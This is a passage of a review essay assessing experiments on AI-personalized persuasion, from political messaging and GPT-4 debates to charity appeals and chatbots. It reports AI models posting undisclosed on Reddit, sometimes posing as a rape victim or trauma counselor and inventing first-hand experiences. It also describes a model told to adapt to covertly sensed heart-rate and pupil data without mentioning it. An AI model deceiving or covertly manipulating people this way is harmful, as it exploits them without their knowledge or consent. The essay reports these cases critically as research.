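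The second explanation is that the voter data were too simple. Teeny and Matz described the ten attributes as "simple sociodemographics", in contrast to the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research, and wrote that a null result was to be expected. Hackenburg and Margetts found this puzzling. They cited decades of political science in which party, race, age and gender play a large part in people's attitudes, their votes and how they receive messages. They added that real campaigns have and use these attributes but rarely have voters' personality scores. They also noted that, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited, their experiment had measured attitude change in a large sample.

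Hackenburg and Margetts have the stronger practical argument. To learn what a campaign could do with GPT-4 and a voter file, researchers should test GPT-4 with the data in a voter file. But their appeal to political science is weaker than it seems, because an attribute can predict what people think without predicting which argument will persuade them. Suppose older Americans like NATO more than younger ones do, but an argument about deterring Russia is the most persuasive one for both groups. Age would then predict support for NATO but wouldn't help a campaign choose a message.

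Tailoring a message to an attribute also can't help if the person gives that attribute no weight. A Catholic nurse may think about neither her faith nor her job when she considers sanctions on China. This is a good reason to expect little from demographics, but it doesn't show that personality would work better, since being extraverted may not affect her view of China either. Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones, as the personality studies do, doesn't settle the question, because both may do worse than a general message. On NATO, the message written from the person's true profile beat the one written from a false profile by 4.66 points but lost to the general message.

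The two sides disagree less about the broad conclusion than their exchange suggests. Hackenburg and Margetts said that personalization is not "guaranteed" to make a message more persuasive, and that it may take richer data and a more complex method than many people had assumed. They denied having concluded that it doesn't work. To settle the remaining disagreement, researchers would have to write messages for the same people based on their demographics, their personality and their own stated reasons, and compare all three kinds with one strong general message.

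### Arguing against people's own views

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two experiments that add conversation to the comparison. In May 2024, the researchers recruited 1,862 Americans for a study on immigration and 1,819 for a study on whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom, balancing the samples between Republicans and Democrats. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position, or for one side or the other if the participant had none. Even the generic message therefore depended on one fact about the reader, their position on the issue.

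About 310 people in each study received each of these treatments:

- **A generic message**, for which GPT-4 had no other information about the reader.
- **A microtargeted message**, for which it had the reader's answers to questions about age, religion, income, job, party, ideology and other background.
- **Direct persuasion**, a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4 gave arguments and responded to what the person wrote.
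- **Motivational interviewing**, also six turns, in which GPT-4 offered no new arguments. It asked questions and reflected people's answers back to them, so that they might find their own reasons to change their minds. The technique comes from counselling.

Two control groups read or chatted about board games instead. Participants answered three policy questions before and after, and the researchers compared how far their answers shifted.

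The generic message, the microtargeted message and direct persuasion had similar effects, within the overall range of about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest, and its effect on immigration attitudes was not significant, although the paper's abstract reports significant attitude change for all four treatments. The researchers had predicted that the treatments would work better in the order listed, with the generic message weakest and motivational interviewing strongest. People also became more willing, by similar amounts, to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 argued for.

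Motivational interviewing, the treatment that relied most on what people already thought, failed. This suggests that drawing out someone's reasons is of little use if the persuader adds nothing to them. But the method may need more than six short turns, or a person who wants to change. Counsellors usually see people who are ambivalent about something like drinking, while these participants had come to take a survey.

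The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect differences between treatments of more than about 1.5 points, and they argue that theories of persuasion predict differences at least that large. They may be right, but 1.5 points is a large share of effects this small. If a generic message moves people 3 points and a tailored one is a third more persuasive, the gain is 1 point, which these experiments could easily have missed.

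To check that the treatments differed only in presentation, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence. They converted the summaries into numerical representations of their meaning and plotted them. The full texts of generic and microtargeted messages formed separate clusters, but the summaries overlapped heavily. The researchers count this overlap as a strength because it means that one treatment did not happen to get better arguments than another. It also limits what the study can show about tailoring, since GPT-4 seems to have made much the same case in different words to different people. A one-sentence summary can hide differences in emphasis, but the finding fits Teeny and Matz's complaint that GPT-4 had not personalized its messages enough.

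The researchers also asked whether people who had moved towards their opponents' position thought better of those opponents. They measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to see people on the other side as reasonable and to respect them. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those on attitudes. No treatment significantly raised reciprocity in the immigration study, and only the two kinds of conversation did in the education study. GPT-4 often argued in the education study that tolerance of different views is valuable, so people may have been responding to that argument rather than to the experience of a conversation.

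### Conversations with voters in Poland

GPT-4 had information about the person's background in both kinds of conversation, so the American experiments can't show how persuasive a conversation would be without it. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which models argued for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the Polish experiment included a version without personalization for comparison.

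The 2,118 Polish participants chose the policy issue that mattered most to them. They explained in their own words why it mattered and what they thought of the candidates' views on it. A GPT or DeepSeek model then tried to persuade them to support Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in the 2025 presidential election. In the standard version, the model had the person's chosen issue and written reasons, how they intended to vote, how strongly they leaned towards either candidate and how likely they were to vote.

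For 518 people, the researchers told the model to use arguments for "a broad, general audience" and not to adapt to the person's concerns, questions or reactions. It could briefly acknowledge each reply, but then had to return to its own topics. In one of these conversations, the model praised Trzaskowski's record as mayor of Warsaw and his support for the European Union, arguments it could have made to any Polish voter.

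In the standard version, people who talked with the pro-Nawrocki model ended up 9.9 points closer to Nawrocki on a 100-point scale than people who talked with the pro-Trzaskowski model. Without personalization, this gap was 1.6 points smaller, with a 95% interval from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger. Because the gap combines the effects of both models, the average loss per model was about 0.8 points. By contrast, telling the model not to use facts or reasoned arguments, while still giving it all the personal information, made the gap 7.7 points smaller.

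The difference between these two changes is striking, but the estimate for personalization is imprecise. Personalization could have accounted for more than half of the models' effect, or for none of it. Personalization also seemed to matter more for people who leaned towards Nawrocki, though that difference was only just significant (P = 0.046).

Even so, a small estimate is notable because the researchers removed so much from the restricted model. The standard model had people's own reasons as well as a profile, and it could answer their questions. The restricted model had to change the subject whenever someone raised a point of their own, which may be irritating as well as impersonal. Both differences should have made personalization look more valuable than the information alone would be. But models sometimes use personal information clumsily. In a version with shorter instructions, one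 model quoted a voter's own 89-out-of-100 likelihood of voting back to them as proof of how important they found the election.

It is unclear how well this would carry over to a real campaign. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Lin and colleagues' methods for the American experiment suggest otherwise, since they told people beforehand that the AI was neutral and revealed only afterwards that it had been instructed to persuade them. Either way, the participants had agreed to have a conversation about politics, which most voters would not.

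Personalization had a clearer effect on whether Trzaskowski's supporters planned to vote. In the standard version, those who talked with his model put their chance of voting 4.4 points higher than those who talked with his opponent's. Removing personalization reduced this difference by 5.2 points, eliminating it. Among Nawrocki's supporters, however, their own candidate's model did 4.5 points better without personalization, although this difference was not significant.

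## Debates in which the model knows its opponent's profile

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most cited results on personalized persuasion. In the experiment, 900 Americans argued online with either another participant or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received a short profile of the person they were arguing with. GPT-4 with a profile was clearly more persuasive than human debaters without one. It is much less certain that the profile caused the difference, although later papers have sometimes cited the result as if it showed this.

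### The format of the debates

Participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the software matched everyone who had finished with an opponent and drew a topic and a side at random. The 30 topics ranged from school uniforms and the penny to abortion and military aid for Ukraine. Each debate then ran on a timer:

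1. In the first minute, before learning which side they would argue, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5.
2. Both sides had four minutes to write an opening argument.
3. They had three minutes to answer each other's opening.
4. They had three more minutes for a conclusion.

Participants then rated their agreement again and guessed whether they had faced a human or an AI.

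Participants debated either a human or GPT-4, with or without the opponent having access to the participant's profile. Each of these four conditions had 150 debates. In human debates with a profile, only one person could see the other's profile, and the researchers analyzed only the person whose profile was visible.

The team's working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), includes the prompts. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage. When it was given its opponent's profile, it also received the six characteristics, with political orientation marked "important!", and an instruction to use them "astutely" without ever mentioning them.

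Even without a profile, GPT-4 replied to what its opponent had just written. But the opponent did not necessarily believe those arguments, because the software had assigned the sides. For example, someone who opposed school uniforms might have spent ten minutes defending them.

To measure persuasion, Salvi and colleagues converted each rating so that a higher score meant more agreement with the opponent's side. They left the rating unchanged for people who argued against the proposition and subtracted it from 6 for people who argued in favor. If someone defending uniforms went from a 4 to a 3, the converted score rose from 2 to 3, a shift of one point towards the opponent.

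### What "81.2% higher odds" means

People who debated GPT-4 when it had their profile had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without access to their profile. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% chance corresponds to odds of 25 to 75, or 0.33.

The researchers used a partial proportional odds model, which suits ratings that have an order but not necessarily equal steps. In simplified form, for each cutoff a from 1 to 4:

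log [P(score > a) / P(score ≤ a)] = base(a) + prior(a) + β

The score is the converted rating after the debate. The base term describes debates between two humans without profiles, the prior term adjusts for the person's opinion beforehand, and β is the effect of facing a different kind of opponent. Because β is the same at every cutoff, changing the opponent multiplies the odds of a score above 1, 2, 3 or 4 by the same factor, e^β. For GPT-4 with a profile, that factor was 1.812.

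Converting the factor into probabilities requires a baseline. The regression results in the working paper imply that, averaged over different prior opinions, about 25% of people who debated a human without a profile ended on their opponent's side, with a converted score of 4 or 5. This is equivalent to odds of 0.333. Multiplying these odds by the factor of 1.812 gives odds of 0.604, or a probability of about 38% (0.604 / 1.604). The table shows the same calculation for every kind of opponent.

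| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | Approximate share ending on the opponent's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human without profile | Reference | | 25% |
| Human with profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 22% |
| GPT-4 without profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 29% |
| GPT-4 with profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 38% |

Here, "81.2% higher odds" means a rise of about 13 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 5 to 21. The same increase in odds would raise a probability of 5% to 9%, or one of 50% to 64%. Because sides were assigned at random, some participants already agreed with their opponent before the debate, so the 38% is not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed.

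Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was more persuasive "64.4% of the time", excluding ties. This restates the same odds ratio as a percentage (1.812 / 2.812) and does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64.4% of its opponents.

The average shifts were modest. In the working paper, people who debated a human who had no profile of them moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on the five-point scale, while people who debated GPT-4 when it had their profile moved 0.14 points towards it. Much of GPT-4's 0.36-point advantage therefore came from people not moving away from it. The other two groups also moved away from their opponents on average. The researchers suspect that people partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote their own arguments before reading anyone else's. With about 150 people in the group, the 0.14-point shift has a standard error of about 0.10, so it isn't clear that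 these debates moved people towards GPT-4's side.

The human opponents were also paid survey participants who had a few minutes to argue for a side they may not have believed in. Those with a profile got no extra time to use it. Skilled debaters might have done better. When the researchers kept only opponents who agreed with the side they argued, GPT-4 with a profile still did better than humans, but the interval ranged from 6% to 367% higher odds.

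Participants recognized GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time, and those who thought they had faced an AI shifted more towards their opponent. This tendency does not seem to explain most of the effect, since adjusting for participants' guesses only lowered the 81.2% to 70.2%.

### GPT-4 with a profile against GPT-4 without one

Measuring the effect of the profile requires comparing GPT-4 with a profile directly to GPT-4 without one. Comparing each version with humans isn't enough, even though one comparison was significant and the other wasn't, because the difference between those two results may be due to chance.

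Salvi and colleagues directly compared GPT-4 with and without its opponent's profile. Both the working paper and the journal article reported that the profile made a significant difference (P = 0.04), and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. In September 2026, the team published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, the profile raised the odds by an estimated 48.7% (95% interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07), which is not a significant difference. The corrected article states that this comparison alone cannot conclusively establish that personalization gives GPT-4 an additional advantage. It also says that GPT-4's advantage over humans should not be attributed to personalization alone, though it still calls the effect "particularly remarkable".

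The evidence was not strong even at 0.04, so the change to 0.07 matters less than it may seem. Based on the shares in the table, the profile raised the proportion of people ending on GPT-4's side from 29% to 38%, with an interval of 28% to 48%. That range includes both no benefit and a benefit larger than almost any other in the literature on tailoring. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, an 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 350 debates per group instead of 150.

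The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Testing this means comparing how much the profile changed GPT-4's persuasiveness with how much it changed that of humans, who did slightly worse with it. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a P-value of about 0.05 for this comparison, which is borderline significant. GPT-4 may well handle a profile better than someone with four minutes to read it and write an argument, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish that.

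GPT-4 wrote more analytically than humans and was harder to read, but on these and other measures, its style was much the same with and without a profile. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the profile changed which issues it raised. For example, a model arguing for a basic income might mention the freedom to start a business to one person and poverty to another.

If this is right, the limit of one or two sentences may have made tailoring unusually useful. A 200-word general message can include several arguments that appeal to different people, but a single sentence usually has room for only one. This could help explain why the estimated effect of the profile is positive here, while Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from profiles in longer written messages. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the difference could also be due to chance.

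The results by topic are harder to interpret. The researchers divided the topics into three groups by how strong people's opinions about them were, and GPT-4's advantage over humans was not significant for the strongest group (+64.2%, P = 0.14). This doesn't show that tailoring fails against firm opinions, because the confidence interval was very wide and the grouping was questionable. It came from a small preliminary survey that put abortion and the death penalty among the topics with weak opinions and school uniforms among those with strong ones. According to the working paper, the groups matched the strength of the debaters' own opinions very poorly.

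### How later papers cite the figure

The 81.2% figure combines two changes, replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving the debater a profile. The first is easily lost when the figure is repeated. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on how training affects persuasiveness, correctly gives the comparison in its introduction as one with human persuaders who had no personal data, although it also describes the 64.4% as a "success rate". But its methods section attributes the 81.2% to personalization itself, and at one point calls it an increase in the probability of persuasion instead of the odds. An 81.2% increase in the odds would raise a probability of 25% to 38%, whereas the same increase in probability would raise it to 45%.

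The slip affected the study's sample size. Dalmiere and colleagues decided how many people to recruit by converting the odds ratio into an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without a profile converts to only about 0.22, and detecting an effect of that size would require more than twice as many participants.

Their own experiment did not reproduce a large effect. They had GPT-4 tailor texts on ten political issues to seven facts about each reader, including a value the reader had described in their own words. These texts shifted attitudes no more than neutral texts did. But every model-written text was tailored, so this result also can't show whether tailoring helped or hurt.

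*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, an article about medical information, has a milder version of the problem. It cites an 81.2% increase in the odds for GPT-4 with personal information but doesn't give the baseline, which a reader could easily assume is GPT-4 without that information.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Debaters in these experiments knew they were taking part in research, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried personalized arguments on people who did not know they were being studied. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view, even partly.

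The researchers' unsigned extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the system. It filtered out posts that required recent knowledge and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- **General:** the models received only the post's title and text.
- **Personalized:** they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as another model had inferred them.
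- **Community-styled:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after further training on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 wrote the replies for the first two conditions. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a judge model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and an account that appeared to belong to a person posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

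A model inferred each poster's attributes from their last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the prompt, which listed clues to look for, such as mentions of college or retirement, regional slang and local sports teams. The model then chose an age band, a gender and other attributes, or answered "unknown". Any wrong guess would have led to personalization based on a false attribute. The prompt also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

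The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analyzed the 478 that were not later deleted. The table shows how often each kind of reply earned a delta.

| Reply | Share earning a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| General | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-styled | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Comments by ordinary users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The inferred profile added 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 7 points worse to nearly 10 points better. As in the debates, the data are compatible with either no benefit or a considerable one.

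Even the "general" replies were tailored to the poster's reasons, because people on r/ChangeMyView explain why they hold their view. One poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects argued that their degrees were hard to obtain, that they had better-paid options elsewhere and that voters would accept a targeted raise more readily. A model that has read these reasons can answer them, and it may gain little from learning that the poster is probably 35 and progressive. The experiment therefore tested whether demographics add anything when the model already knows the poster's reasons. In the debates, GPT-4's opponents had often argued for a side they hadn't chosen, so GPT-4 might have had more to gain from a profile.

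Community-styled replies, which imitated past winners, earned only about half as many deltas as general ones. But the community-styled replies also came from one model instead of three, so the style may not have caused the difference.

All three kinds of reply did much better than the average human comment. However, that comparison was not randomized, and it was between the best of 16 drafts and all direct replies from ordinary users, including hasty ones. According to the abstract, the result held after adjusting for how quickly the replies appeared.

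The posters had not consented to an experiment and did not know they were arguing with software, which sometimes posed as a rape victim or a trauma counselor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the moderators reported that the university had formally warned the principal investigator. The researchers apologized, decided not to publish the paper and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

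The moderators later released the comments with Reddit's permission, and invented identities were common in them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. A made-up experience can make an argument more persuasive without being tailored to anyone, so some of the models' success may have come from lying about who was speaking. The archive doesn't record each comment's condition, so it can't show whether models with a profile more often pretended to have something in common with the poster.

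## Donation appeals tailored to the right or the wrong person

The Reddit experiment couldn't show how much a wrong guess about a person weakens a message. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured that effect in money. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, they compared general charity appeals with appeals tailored to the reader and appeals tailored to someone very different. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

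### Six appeals and ten cents

Each participant saw six posts on one page, laid out like posts on X and limited to 280 characters each. Each post asked for donations to a different cancer charity. People had written three, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had written the other three. Each set of three had one general appeal, one tailored to the reader and one falsely personalized. Participants didn't know who had written the posts or that any were tailored.

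Participants had a 10-cent bonus, which they could keep or divide among the charities. The posts were fictional, but the charities were real and the researchers passed the donations on. Participants also marked each post "like", "neutral" or "dislike" and rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

To tailor the posts, the researchers sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. For the false profile, they reversed every attribute, so an older, religious, right-leaning man saw a post written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. The 35 to 54 age group has no opposite, so they assigned people in it "young" or "old" at random. These profiles were about as wrong as possible. A real charity's database would more often have only one attribute wrong, which would probably do less damage.

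### What people gave

In the second experiment, posts tailored to the reader received an average of 1.37 cents, general posts 1.11 cents and falsely personalized posts 1.10 cents. Correctly tailored posts outperformed general ones by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.21, P = 0.010). In the first experiment, this advantage was 0.02 standard deviations and not significant. Only the difference between the right profile and the wrong one was significant there, at 0.09 standard deviations (P = 0.013).

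Falsely personalized appeals raised the least in both experiments, but never significantly less than general appeals. In the second experiment, the difference between the two was a hundredth of a cent. The paper's abstract mentions a "penalty for false personalization" in the first experiment, but for donations that penalty is relative to correctly personalized appeals, not general ones.

Readers did rate GPT-4.5's posts as less persuasive when they were tailored to the wrong person. In the second experiment, these posts scored 4.55 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for its general posts and 4.93 for its correctly tailored ones. The first experiment had a similar pattern. But the profile made no significant difference to the ratings of human-written posts in either experiment. Perhaps GPT-4.5 followed the profiles more obviously than people did, so readers could more easily tell that its mistargeted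 posts were meant for someone else, but the researchers didn't test this.

People in the experiments divided 10 cents among six similar cancer charities, so the results don't show that tailoring made anyone more generous. When appeals appear side by side, a small preference for one text can decide where a cent goes. A charity whose appeal appears alone might gain less from tailoring.

### Why tailoring helped only the second time

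The second experiment used new participants and new human writers. The writers in the first were 16 graduate students and postgraduates with training in behavioural science, who wrote for all kinds of people. Those in the second were 164 ordinary Americans, who had to persuade "someone like you" in the tailored posts. The writers of the ten most successful posts each won $10. Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the writers had more in common with the recipients.

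This explanation has a serious problem: GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments. If better-matched authors had made the difference, tailoring should have improved only for the human posts. The published standard errors and P-values make it possible to estimate what correct tailoring added for each kind of author:

| Author | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.05 cents | +0.22 cents |
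| GPT-4.5 | +0.07 cents | +0.27 cents |

The benefit of tailoring grew at least as much for GPT-4.5, whose posts hadn't changed, as it did for the humans. The new human posts could have increased GPT-4.5's donations, since weaker competitors leave more money for everyone else, but that should have helped its general posts as well as its tailored ones.

Chance is a simpler explanation. Across all posts, tailoring added about 0.06 cents in the first experiment and 0.26 in the second, a difference that isn't quite significant (P is roughly 0.07). Pooling the experiments gives a gain of about 0.14 cents (95% interval 0.03 to 0.25), around an eighth of what a general post raised in the second experiment.

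This result is some of the better evidence that a tailored message can persuade more than a general one, because it measures what people did with money, although only a few cents that the researchers had given them. It differs from Hackenburg and Margetts' result for political messages. As in the debates with GPT-4, the short format may have made tailoring more useful.

### How accurate a profile has to be

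As in the invented example about meat, tailoring helps overall once the total gain from readers with correct profiles exceeds the total loss from the others. The share of profiles that must be correct is the loss from a wrong profile divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one. The table applies this formula to GPT-4.5's posts, again using estimates for the donations.

| Outcome | Right profile minus general | Wrong profile minus general | Accuracy needed |
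|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, first experiment | +0.07 cents | −0.12 cents | About 63% |
| Donations, second experiment | +0.27 cents | −0.05 cents | About 16% |
| Likes, second experiment (−1 to 1) | +0.03 | −0.19 | About 86% |
| Rated persuasiveness, second experiment (1 to 7) | −0.01 | −0.39 | Tailoring never pays |

The donation figures are very rough. Each difference has a standard error of 0.10 to 0.12 cents, so the data are compatible with a wrong profile not lowering donations and, in the first experiment, with a right profile not raising them. The calculation also treats a profile as either entirely right or entirely reversed.

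A charity that wants people to like its posts needs accurate data about them, because a post tailored to the wrong person loses far more approval than a well-tailored one gains. If the charity only wants immediate donations, a wrong profile may hardly matter. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to send general appeals when they doubt their data. The ratings support this advice better than the donations do. However, a post that annoys people could also reduce their future donations, which a single session can't measure.

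### Replies that draw on a conversation

Tailoring can also draw on what people have written themselves. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, tested this on counterspeech, which is a reply meant to challenge an abusive comment and make the conversation civil again. Most systems generate counterspeech from the comment alone.

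The researchers collected 128 toxic comments from five political communities on Reddit and had Llama 2, an older open model, answer each one in 36 ways. In some versions, the model also saw up to two preceding messages, ten of the user's earlier comments or a summary of the user's style and interests. In others, they trained it further on examples of counterspeech or ordinary Reddit conversations.

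The researchers then chose seven versions for people to rate, including a general one based on the toxic comment alone. One group of 2,444 people saw only the comments and replies, while another 2,353 also saw the context. Both groups judged, among other things, whether a reply would persuade the comment's author to return to the conversation politely.

Only two versions did significantly better than the general replies on this question, and both used the original model with a simple prompt. The version that used the preceding messages and the user's history did better among raters who saw no context, while the version that used only the preceding messages did better among raters who saw the context. The four versions with further training did worse than the general one on nearly everything, although raters thought they sounded less like AI.

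The extra training, not the context, seems to have caused those failures, because two of the versions had the same information about the conversation and the user. The original model always produced something recognizable as moderation, such as a request to be respectful. After further training, 91% of its replies contained nothing of the kind. One reply to a rant about political slogans was just, "I think it's more about the color than anything else."

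Even with earlier messages as context, the model could misinterpret a user. When one user wrote that they had forgotten about "that idiot", the model used those messages to produce a reply telling them not to insult the residents of Saskatchewan. The reply drew on a specific detail from the conversation but probably mistook who the idiot was.

The evidence that context helps is weaker than the title suggests. Replies based on both the conversation and the user's history averaged 74 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while the general replies averaged 56, so raters may have preferred the longer replies for being more thorough. Raters also agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. The researchers didn't test replies based on a different user's history, so the preference may not have depended on whose history was used.

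Above all, the raters were guessing how a stranger would react, and a reply that looks persuasive to an onlooker may irritate the person who receives it. Cima and colleagues point to an earlier field experiment in which replies tailored to hateful posts increased toxicity, while general warnings reduced later hateful posting.

### The same arguments in personal terms

Replies fitted to a conversation differ from general ones in both content and style. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, kept the arguments fixed and tailored only how a chatbot explained them. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning an automatic flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts'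 evaluation from 0 to 100.

Participants then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It had the same set of counterarguments for everyone. In the contextualized versions, it said it would explain things in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and it drew analogies from them. In the warm versions, it praised the participant's questions and used emojis. The table shows how many points participants' confidence in the experts fell.

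| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| General explanation | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Contextualized explanation | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The plain chatbot was the most persuasive. Adding personal references reduced its effect by 7.6 points (95% interval 1.0 to 14.2) after adjustment for differences between participants. Adding the same references to a chatbot with a warm tone increased its effect by 4.1 points, which wasn't significant. Averaged over the two tones, personal references lowered persuasion by 1.7 points, with an interval from 6.4 points lower to 2.9 higher.

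Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments. Contextualized answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words added nothing about the budget. But the warm chatbot's answers grew by the same amount without becoming less persuasive, so length can't explain the whole pattern. The researchers also suggest that personal references suit a friendly chatbot but seem out of place in a neutral one. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the crossover needs to be replicated before anyone designs a chatbot around it.

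Contextualization may also have done poorly because the researchers had told people in those conditions that the chatbot would use their background to tailor its answers. This may have made some of them wary, whereas Caffier and colleagues' participants had no warning.

None of this had a detectable effect on what people decided. Of those who had approved the budget at first, 57% rejected it after the conversation, with between 54% and 60% doing so in every condition. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds without one. The experiment also tested only a narrow kind of tailoring, since the chatbot couldn't choose different arguments for different people.

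### Signals that people do not know they are sending

A chatbot can also adapt to information that people never chose to give it. The experiment in *Sensed but Not Told* used a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each of the 24 participants had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had selected beforehand.

In two of the conversations, the model received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupils had varied while the person listened to its last message and answered it. It was also instructed to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor the instructions. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation, so the first two tested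 it without their knowledge.

While the sensing was secret, people rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33, a difference of 1.42 points (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with the adaptive chatbot than with the ordinary one, on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the adaptive chatbot and 12 of 46 with the ordinary one.

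These effects are large, but the signals may not have caused them, because the adaptive chatbot differed from the ordinary one in its instructions as well as its data. In a small preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the instruction and the data, in 15% when it had only the instruction, and in 3% when it had only the data. The combination clearly changed what the model wrote, but this doesn't mean the model read anyone's emotions correctly.

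The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions and had slightly shorter conversations. A question mark appeared in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% for the ordinary chatbot. People may simply find statements more convincing than repeated questions. If so, the same instruction to be more assertive would work on everyone, without sensors.

The researchers could settle this by giving the model the same instructions with another participant's heart rate and pupil data. The experiment did not test a false profile like this, and with only 24 participants from a university, a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

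After participants learned about the sensing, the adaptive chatbot's advantage in the ratings fell to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Its effect on attitudes did not clearly fall, although the estimates are imprecise. The announcement always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot may also have contributed to the drop in ratings. One participant who knew about the sensing said they still couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

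### When models stand in for the participants

Adding control conditions, such as false profiles, requires more participants, and language models can simulate them cheaply. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested whether simulated participants respond like people. They first ran 15,000 simulated conversations to help design chatbots that encourage environmentally friendly behaviour. These simulations, like earlier research, suggested that people engage with and trust a chatbot more when it remembers personal details.

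The main experiment had three kinds of participants: about 1,200 real Americans, copies of them that a model played using their traits, and 1,200 invented people. They read a fixed text or talked to either an impersonal or a personalized chatbot. The personalized chatbot asked about things like their age, hobbies and location, then about what kept them from living more sustainably.

Real people hardly changed. After adjustment for starting views, the simulated copies ended up 7.5 points higher than real people on a 100-point scale of belief in climate change, and the invented people 11.1 points higher. A researcher who had tested the chatbots only on simulated people would have expected the personalized one to have a substantial effect on real people.

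The personalized chatbot was less persuasive than the impersonal one when all three kinds of participants were pooled. The impersonal chatbot raised belief in climate change by 3.2 points more than the fixed text did, and the personalized chatbot by 1.5 points more. Two-thirds of that sample were simulated or invented, so both figures probably exaggerate the effect on real people. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to personalization, because both conversations had five rounds and the personalized chatbot spent the first two collecting details while the impersonal one was already making its case.

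Exaggeration would matter less if simulated people ranked messages in the same order as real people. Doudkin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between the average climate beliefs of simulated and real people after each of four persuasion strategies. With only four strategies, this isn't significant (P = 0.11), so it doesn't show that the simulated people had the order backwards. But it gives a campaign no reason to trust them to pick the strategy that would work best on real people.

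## Chatbots that find and answer a person's concerns

A persuader that knows someone's age or politics still has to guess what that person cares about. Between 2018 and 2021, Anthony Hunter, Lisa Chalaguine, Emmanuel Hadoux and colleagues at University College London (UCL) built chatbots that stored concerns as labels, looked for them in what people said and used them to choose replies.

This work predates ChatGPT, and the chatbots could only select replies that people had written in advance. That made them clumsy to talk to, but it also lets researchers trace how each reply was selected and test how much matching an argument to a person's concern adds to its persuasiveness.

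### Concerns and argument graphs

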